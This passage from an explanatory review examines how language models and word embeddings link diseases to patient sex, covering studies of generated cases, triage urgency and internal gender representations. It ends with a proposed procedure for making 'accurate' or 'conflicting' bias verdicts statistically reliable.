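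The researchers argue that real prevalence can't explain the psychiatry result. Depression and anxiety are only 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, so a model that reflected those rates would sometimes answer "male". But a model forced to choose could learn those rates and still answer "female" every time, because that is the most accurate guess when two-thirds of patients are women. The models in this study, however, drew their answers at random. By the temperature formula, a learned ratio of 2 to 1 would become 4 to 1 at the study's middle setting of 0.5, so one answer in five should have been "male".

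The evidence is also limited. The 50 cases cover 44 specialties, so the psychiatry result may rest on a single case that each model was given ten times. When the models could decline to guess, GPT-4o-mini always declined, and the other three declined in 58% to 84% of cases. The guesses therefore show which sex a model picks when it has to choose, but not that it would mention a sex unprompted.

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, ran into a different problem: the reference figures disagree. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) has inattentive, hyperactive-impulsive and combined types. The researchers had GPT-4o match each of a set of sentences describing symptoms to "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". In a second version, first names such as "Kristin" and "Shawn" replaced the words for women and men.

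They compared the answers with 2,110 adults diagnosed at Dutch clinics, of whom 61% were women. Most studies instead find 1.6 to 2 males per female, which would make women 33% to 38% of patients. Those studies cover ADHD as a whole, so the last column of the table is only a rough comparison.

| ADHD type and answer options | Women in GPT-4o's answers | Verdict by Dutch clinics | Verdict by usual ratio |
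|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, "women" or "men" | 80.4% | Exaggerated | Conflicting |
| Inattentive, first names | 38.5% | Conflicting | About right |
| Combined, "women" or "men" | 93.1% | Exaggerated | Conflicting |
| Combined, first names | 60.7% | About right | Conflicting |

Each judgement of a model's accuracy depends on which reference is used, and neither is obviously the right one. The clinic figures count adults who came for an assessment, and some of the women may have come because nobody had noticed their ADHD in childhood. The usual figures may undercount women because of such missed diagnoses.

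Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the explicit words "women" and "men" may have triggered an overcorrection from training meant to prevent bias. A preference for the first option would also produce more female answers with the words than with the names, because "women" always came before "men" in the list of options, while the male name always came before the female one. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

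### When the sex is known and the disease is not

Doctors usually know a patient's sex and want to know the disease. *Hearsay* (2026) tested associations from sex to disease by asking three flagship models to diagnose a medical image that was not supplied. GPT-5.4 named diseases for all 36 combinations of image type, age, sex and race. For the supposed MRI scans, 77% of its diagnoses for young women were multiple sclerosis, 98% for older women were meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining), and 69% for older men were glioma (a different brain tumour). Claude Opus 4.7 refused to answer for most combinations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom named a disease.

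The sex differences in a model's diagnoses needn't match those in the patients it describes. Many models write mostly about women when asked for depressed patients, but in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, the models' odds of diagnosing depression were half as high for a woman as for a man with the same symptoms. However, each case allowed only one diagnosis, so anything that made another diagnosis more likely for women would have made depression less likely.

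Even an association in the right direction can harm patients. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same complaint of two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied only the patient's age and gender. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which can come from a tumour or from idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH). IIH has no known cause, is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it outside hospital, but it can cause permanent vision loss if treated too late.

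The table shows how often each model sent the patient to an emergency room, out of 30 runs per group.

| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 93% | 73% |

At age 65, when IIH is rare, the gap disappeared in all three models. Wong concludes that the models diagnose IIH in young women and then treat the case as less urgent.

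An invented example shows what is wrong with that reasoning. Suppose that in one city, ten women and ten men have these symptoms because of a tumour, and 70 women and ten men have them because of IIH. The chance of a tumour is then 12.5% for a woman with these symptoms and 50% for a man. The woman's chance is lower only because more women have IIH, since as many women as men have tumours. A model would be right to give IIH a higher probability in the woman, but if it sends every woman to an ordinary appointment, all ten women with tumours will wait.

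Wong's explanation fits some of the results better than others. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, a small gap compared with that in emergency referrals. It differed more in raising the possibility of a tumour, which it did for a third of the young men and none of the young women. Gemini 3.5 Flash diagnosed IIH in 77% of the young men and mentioned a possible mass for most patients of both sexes.

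The study also covers only one set of symptoms, and Wong didn't compare the models with doctors. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit based on 9,368 emergency records, points out that written cases leave out a lot. For example, a triage nurse can see how hard a patient is breathing.

### Finding patient gender inside a model

Tests of a model's output can't show where its associations come from. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for representations of patient gender inside OLMo-7B-Instruct. Women made up 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients this open model generated. The model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which turns every word or piece of a word into a new list of numbers.

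They used a method called activation patching. First they ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and saved the numbers that one part of a layer produced at the word "Male". Then they ran a request for a multiple sclerosis case and, at one position in the text, replaced the model's own numbers with the saved ones. If $p$ is the probability that the model calls the patient male before the change and $p_*$ is the probability afterwards, the effect is

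$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_*-p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0 means the change did nothing, and a score of 1 means the patient is certain to be male. The researchers repeated the change at every layer and position, using six diseases that the model associates with women. The effect was concentrated in layer 18, at the last piece of the disease's name.

Copying the numbers into that position wasn't enough to change the patient's gender in full cases. But when Ahsan and colleagues doubled them, every multiple sclerosis patient became a man, and the rest of the case stayed much the same. The numbers for "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer had a similar effect. Outside medicine, they also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. So the model seems to store the link between prostate cancer and men in much the same form as it stores the fact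 that a person is male.

The model encodes information about gender at the position of the disease's name, before it writes anything about the patient. This is the closest parallel in a text-generating model to a disease term's gender association in an embedding.

Ahsan and colleagues used the same method to test for an effect on predictions. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female numbers patched in than with male numbers. Stating the gender in the prompt gave almost the same difference, 3.6 points. The direction matches the usual figures for depression, but we can't tell from these summaries whether the size is right.

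Patching doesn't correct a sex ratio, though. It made every multiple sclerosis patient male, when about a quarter should be. The doubled numbers are also stronger than anything in the original sentence, so the experiment shows that this position can control gender, but not that the model normally relies on it alone.

### What should the ratio be?

Ducel and colleagues consider two targets for correcting a model's sex ratios, equal numbers of men and women and real prevalence, and reject both. Equal numbers would be unrealistic for diseases with a biological sex difference. Real prevalence, they argue, reflects doctors' stereotypes. Doctors overlook depression and osteoporosis in men and heart attacks in women, so the statistics undercount these patients. A model that copied the statistics would reinforce the idea that such patients don't exist. Social conditions also affect the true rates,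 since poverty and violence raise the risk of depression and women face more of both.

Medical records can undercount patients of one sex, but they still rule out most of the sex ratios these models produce. If doctors miss heart attacks in women, the true share of women is above the recorded 40%, and the models' 11% is even further off. For depression, the models wrote 1.8 men per woman, while the records show two women per man. Both could be right only if a woman with depression were 3.6 times as likely to be diagnosed as a man with depression, and surveys that don't depend on doctors also find more depression in women.

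The objection that a difference has social causes is weaker. If poverty makes more women depressed, a realistic set of patients should still include those women.

Their worry about reinforcing stereotypes applies more to exaggerated ratios than to real ones. A set of depression cases in which a third of the patients are men doesn't suggest that men don't get depressed. But they have a point about diseases with very lopsided sex ratios. If men made up 0.7% of breast cancer cases, as they do in reality, about half of all sets of 100 cases would include no men, and a medical student could finish the course without seeing a male case.

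The right sex ratio depends on what the cases are for. Someone testing how a symptom checker will perform in a whole population needs cases with realistic proportions. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* notes that researchers rarely check whether their cases match the population, and that random sampling can miss rare but critical conditions. A teacher may want more male breast cancer patients than a random sample would include.

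For experiments on bias, *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) assigns each simulated patient's gender independently of the type of trauma, although the two are linked in real patients. If most of the simulated women had suffered one kind of trauma and most of the men another, a researcher couldn't tell whether a program was responding to the gender or to the trauma.

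Ducel and colleagues recommend stating the patient's gender in every prompt. This lets the user control the mix of men and women, but the user still has to decide how many of each to ask for. The user would also have to count how many of each the model produced, because the French models often ignored requests for a man with breast cancer.

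## How can a verdict of accurate or conflicting be made reliable?

A reliable verdict needs a score that stays much the same when the gender words, sentence or training run change, and a reference figure chosen before anyone sees that score. The published verdicts on depression meet neither requirement. They rest on two scores from Sogancioglu and colleagues, −0.11 in Clinical-BERT and −0.01 in BioWordVec (negative scores indicate a male association). Each score comes from a single list of gender words, and the Clinical-BERT score also depends on a single sentence. With so little evidence, the right verdict may be "undetermined", which the original definitions don't include.

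### The choice of gender words

Researchers often copy their gender words from earlier papers. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias, and 7 of those papers reused lists from previous bias research. They measured how close six published lists of female words lay to unpleasant words in embeddings of book reviews. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but their results varied widely for reviews of history and biography. They also found that shuffling the standard gender pairs, so that "she" was no longer paired with "he", made the single dominant gender direction disappear.

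Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 job titles for gender bias in the Google News embedding, using each of ten gender word pairs separately. Only about a quarter of the titles leaned the same way for every pair. Scored with RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". The result could also differ between the singular and plural of a word. With "she" and "he" and a cosine score, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

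Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, seem to disagree, because they found acceptable consistency across 23 gender pairs. But their statistic, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of pairs. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs reaches the usual threshold of 0.7. So both results can be right, and the practical lesson is to average over many pairs rather than rely on one. Averaging doesn't solve every problem, however. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites an argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions, in which case any single direction misses much of it.

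### Frequent words lean male

A disease term's score also depends on how common the term is. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) found that very frequent words tend to lean male in word2vec and GloVe embeddings. To test whether the text caused this, they shuffled the words of Wikipedia at random, which destroys every real association, and trained new embeddings. Frequent words still leaned male, so the method must cause the lean. They suspect the embeddings pick up the difference in frequency between the gender words, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times.

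This could affect the verdict on depression. The word "depression" is probably more common than "schizophrenia" or "OCD", and it is the only one of the five disorders Sogancioglu and colleagues scored that leans male. The effect may be weaker in hospital notes, where "he" and "she" should be closer in frequency. Nobody has repeated the shuffling test on medical text.

Valentini and colleagues also tried pointwise mutual information, which doesn't use the embedding. It compares how often a term occurs near female words and near male words by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. The measure showed no clear dependence on word frequency, only a slight male skew at every frequency level. However, it requires the training text and misses indirect associations, where a term and the gendered words occur near the same other words but not near each other.

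### Sentences and training runs

With a contextual embedding, the sentence around the term can matter as much as the term. Sogancioglu and colleagues gave Clinical-BERT sentences with the patient's gender left blank. The model gave "male" a probability of 0.70 for a patient admitted after an overdose and 0.69 for a patient whom a personality test found highly introverted. The topics have little in common, but both sentences open with the age, "old", the blank and "pt" (short for "patient"), and that opening may have determined the answer. The problem persists in newer models that generate text. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) describes gender biases in these models as brittle, and tests how they change when the prompt makes the purpose of the test more or less obvious.

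Training also adds some noise to the scores. Du and colleagues trained each of their embeddings 32 times from different random starting points, and most words got similar scores each time. Scores for rare words varied more, which is a concern for rare diseases. They also found that three scoring rules, including RIPA and a cosine score, often gave conflicting scores for the same word.

Deliberate changes in training can affect measured bias more than chance does. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for hiring, found that fine-tuning by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, significantly raised measured bias on two benchmarks. A verdict therefore applies only to the model release that was tested.

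### Is cosine similarity meaningful?

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic doubt about whether cosine similarity is meaningful. They studied linear models, such as those used to recommend films, that learn one set of vectors for users and another for items. Some ways of training these models determine the dot products between the two sets but not the angles within either set, so the cosine between two items is arbitrary.

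Word2vec isn't one of these linear models, but it too learns from dot products between two sets of vectors, one for words in focus and one for neighbours. The invented vectors from the earlier worked example show what could go wrong. "Migraine" was (2, 2, 1), "she" minus "he" was (4, −4, 2), and the cosine between them was 0.11, a female lean. Now double the second number in every word vector and halve it in every neighbour vector. All the dot products between the two sets stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But "migraine" is now (2, 4, 1), the gender difference is (4, −8, 2), and the cosine is

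$$\frac{2\cdot4-4\cdot8+1\cdot2}{\sqrt{21}\,\sqrt{84}}=\frac{-22}{42}=-0.52$$

The same model, with the same knowledge of the text, now has a strong male lean for migraine.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training. If training keeps every vector at length 1, stretching one dimension would break that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed the angles between them. This defence doesn't cover BioWordVec, which is trained with fastText, because fastText doesn't fix vector lengths during training.

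The danger is probably smaller in practice than in the example, because Du and colleagues trained their embeddings 32 times and would have seen erratic scores if each run had stretched the dimensions differently. But a stable score can still be wrong, so researchers need to check cosines against something outside the embedding.

### Where is zero?

A verdict also depends on a neutral term scoring zero, which requires the vectors to be evenly spread. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) shows that real embeddings are far from this. The average cosine between randomly sampled vectors is 0.192 in a GloVe embedding and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early text-generating model. The vectors share a large common part, and if that part points even slightly towards the male words, every disease will seem to lean male.

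A correction called whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Across ten standard WEAT tests on seven models, whitening changed more than 30% of the 70 results from significant to not significant or the reverse, and it moved effect sizes both up and down. None of the tests paired diseases with gender, but the same correction would work for tests that do.

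The scores that Sogancioglu and colleagues published for five disorders show how much depends on the zero point.

| Disorder | More common in | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Women | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Schizophrenia | Men, slightly | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Bipolar disorder | About equal | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| OCD | Uncertain | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | Men | 0.10 | 0.19 |

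The average BioWordVec score is 0.10. If that were the neutral point, depression would have a clear male lean of −0.11, and schizophrenia would have a slight male lean, which would be accurate. If neutral medical terms averaged −0.05 instead, depression would lean female. Nobody has published the average for neutral medical terms.

The order of the scores is also suspicious. Antisocial personality disorder is the most female term in both embeddings and depression the most male, roughly the reverse of the clinical evidence. Switching all the signs would make depression, schizophrenia and antisocial personality disorder agree with the literature. The sign of a gender direction is arbitrary until someone chooses which end is female, and Sogancioglu and colleagues don't explain how they did so. However, a later study by Sogancioglu and Kaya gives some evidence that the signs were not reversed.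 Classifiers using these two embeddings mostly missed fewer cases of depression in the male versions of notes, and this result doesn't depend on the sign of any gender direction.

### A procedure

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise researchers for treating a cosine as a social measure without first showing that it measures the right thing. They propose several checks, including testing the measure on known cases and subtracting a neutral baseline. The following procedure adapts these ideas to disease terms.

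1. Choose the population and the kind of reference figure before scoring anything. Whether the figure should be diagnosed or underlying prevalence depends on what the program is for, and it should come from similar patients. Gray and Wu found the sex ratios for their neutral conditions by searching the web for each condition's "male vs. female rate", which is quick but can mix incidence with prevalence.

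2. Set a band of sex ratios that count as equal. Gray and Wu's limit of 1.25 to 1 is a reasonable default, so any female-to-male ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 falls inside. Bipolar disorder (1.08) and schizophrenia (0.90) then count as equal, and their verdicts no longer depend on a difference of a tenth or less.

3. Score the term with several lists of gender words and, for a contextual model, several sentences like those in real notes. The lists should contain words for people and no organs, because "prostate" and "ovary" pull the gender direction towards anatomy. Fix the sign, then try the measure on conditions whose sex difference is large and whose names contain no organ, such as osteoporosis and colour blindness. If it gets these wrong, stop.

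4. Score a few hundred neutral medical terms that are about as frequent as the disease term, using the same gender words and sentences. Suitable terms include laboratory tests, equipment and conditions inside the band. The disease's lean is its distance from their average, in units of their standard deviation:

$$z=\frac{s(\text{disease})-\operatorname{mean}\,s(\text{neutral})}{\operatorname{std}\,s(\text{neutral})}$$

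5. Give an interval for $z$. Antoniak and Mimno trained each of their embeddings on 20 random resamples of the text, and the spread of $z$ across such resamples, word lists and sentences would give a fair interval. For GloVe there is a shortcut. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, estimate how uncertain each vector is because of sparse data, without retraining.

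6. Call the lean clear only if the whole interval lies above 2 or below −2, a range that about one neutral term in twenty would reach by chance. Then read off the verdict.

| Reference figure | Clear female lean | Clear male lean | Interval within ±2 | Interval crosses 2 or −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common in women | Accurate | Conflicting | Missed difference | Undetermined |
| More common in men | Conflicting | Accurate | Missed difference | Undetermined |
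| Inside the band | Conflicting | Conflicting | No bias, and none expected | Undetermined |

If the reference figure is too uncertain to place in a row, the verdict is "undetermined" whatever the score. "Missed difference" covers a case the original definitions leave out. It differs from "undetermined" because the measurement is precise enough to show that the lean is absent or small.

Researchers skip step 5 most often. Rios and colleagues gave 95% intervals for their results on groups of words but none for individual words, and it was the individual words that switched sides from one decade to the next. They also acknowledge that their WEAT scores can change with the exact word list.

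### When there are many diseases

A researcher with reference figures for dozens of diseases should correlate the scores with the logarithm of the sex ratio before judging individual diseases. The logarithm puts 2:1 and 1:2 at equal distances from zero. Calculating the correlation doesn't require knowing which score is neutral. Fitting a line to the data gives an estimate of the neutral score, which is the score the line predicts for a sex ratio of 1.

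Diseases that occur in only one sex should be left out of this calculation, since a handful of them can produce most of a correlation. The list of diseases also has to be fairly long. The NERO study found a correlation of 0.44 across 261 diseases. With 30 diseases, the 95% confidence interval around the same result would run from 0.09 to 0.69, which barely excludes zero. A strong correlation doesn't rule out an error on any particular disease, so someone building a depression detector still needs a verdict on depression.

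### Depression

The first two steps are easy for depression if the researcher accepts the usual diagnostic criteria. The female-to-male ratio is about 1.5 to 1.9 in the general population and still about 1.4 among people over 70, so depression lies outside the band on the female side.

The BioWordVec score of −0.01 for depression is too small to support a verdict of accurate or conflicting, so the verdict is undetermined. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson scored about 48,000 common words in the Google News embedding, which provides a rough scale for comparison. Those scores averaged −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.053, so −0.01 is less than a fifth of a standard deviation from the average. For job titles, switching from one gender pair to another changed the score by at least 0.053 in 69% of cases, which is more than five times the size of the score for depression. Their embedding and score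 differ slightly from those of Sogancioglu and colleagues, but not enough to make a score this small meaningful. Without a neutral baseline, it is also unclear which side of neutral the term is on.

The Clinical-BERT score of −0.11 deserves more attention because it lies about two standard deviations out on the same scale. The other four disorders, which were put into the same sentence, give a rough comparison. If their scores come from a bell curve, a fifth score from the same group should fall between −0.03 and 0.17 about 95% of the time. The score for depression is well outside that range. In BioWordVec, its score of −0.01 is inside the corresponding range of −0.09 to 0.33. Something therefore sets "depression" apart in Clinical-BERT, but the other four disorders have longer and probably rarer names, so they are a poor substitute for neutral terms of equal frequency. *Problems with Cosine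 as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports that the cosine between two uses of a word with the same meaning falls by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubles, so frequency could account for part of the gap.

A verdict of conflicting would require the −0.11 to stay clearly negative with other gender words and in sentences a clinician might write, such as "history of depression". The value and its whole interval would also have to lie more than two standard deviations below frequency-matched neutral terms. Someone also needs to confirm the sign and explain why the fill-in-the-blank test seemed to suggest the opposite. Clinical-BERT is public, so these checks don't require retraining. Until someone does them, the verdict is undetermined, although the male lean of the wider list of depression words makes "conflicting" more likely.

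### Anxiety and breast cancer

For anxiety disorders the reference figure is about 1.6, which is outside the band. Sogancioglu and colleagues report that "anxiety" leans female but give no score. The later list of depression words, which includes "anxiety", leans male overall in both clinical embeddings. The single word could still lean female, but this result hardly suggests a strong lean. A new test should also separate the disorder from ordinary nervousness, for example by scoring "generalised anxiety disorder" as well as "anxiety".

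Breast cancer has the opposite problem. The reference figure is beyond dispute, and the term's embedding almost certainly leans female, but that lean might come only from the word "breast". A researcher could test this by comparing "breast cancer" with "breast" followed by neutral nouns, or by scoring a name without the organ, such as "ductal carcinoma in situ", an early form of the disease. Gray and Wu's benchmark can't be used for this test because it gives one score for 12 conditions combined.

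| Disease | Reference figure | Published score | Verdict for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, BioWordVec | More common in women | −0.01 | Undetermined |
| Depression, Clinical-BERT | More common in women | −0.11 | Undetermined, probably conflicting |
| Anxiety disorders | More common in women | None, described as female | Undetermined |
| Breast cancer | Far more common in women | None, described as female | Undetermined, probably accurate |

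### Asking experts instead

Sogancioglu and colleagues suggest medical experts as an alternative to statistics. Experts could help with conditions such as OCD and antisocial personality disorder, for which the Global Burden of Disease study has no separate estimate. Rios and colleagues have already used clinicians as a standard for embeddings. They chose their training settings by comparing cosines with four medical residents' ratings of how closely pairs of medical concepts were related, but those ratings did not concern gender.

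Experts may share the biases under test, as Sogancioglu and colleagues acknowledge. They cite research which found that doctors unconsciously hold negative stereotypes and that educational resources in healthcare contain gender bias. This problem is especially serious for word embeddings because doctors and nurses wrote much of the training text. If the same bias shaped both the text and the experts' judgments, their agreement with the embedding is not independent evidence. For example, clinicians who think of depression as a women's illness may diagnose it more readily in women, write about it that way and then confirm the resulting association when a researcher asks them.

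Statistics drawn from medical records have the same weakness, since they count diagnoses made by the same doctors. Population surveys are less affected, so a good survey should outrank a panel of clinicians on which sex has a disease more often. Where no survey exists, a researcher can at least test the panel. Each expert would privately estimate sex ratios, without seeing the embedding's scores, for a list that mixes the disputed disease with others whose ratios are well established. If the experts exaggerate the known ratios or disagree widely about the disputed one, the verdict should stay undetermined.

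Experts are more useful for questions that statistics can't answer. They can judge whether a published study used a sensible definition of the disease, or whether "depression" in a given note refers to mood. Li and colleagues recommend having independent experts examine the highest- and lowest-scoring cases and say which cues seem to drive the scores. Rios and colleagues found that "hysteria" leaned female in the abstracts of the 2010s, but they couldn't tell whether researchers still linked the condition to women or were writing about the history of the diagnosis. A historian of medicine could probably settle that by reading a sample of the abstracts. Gray and Wu leave it to health professionals to decide whether a given association is desirable in a particular use.
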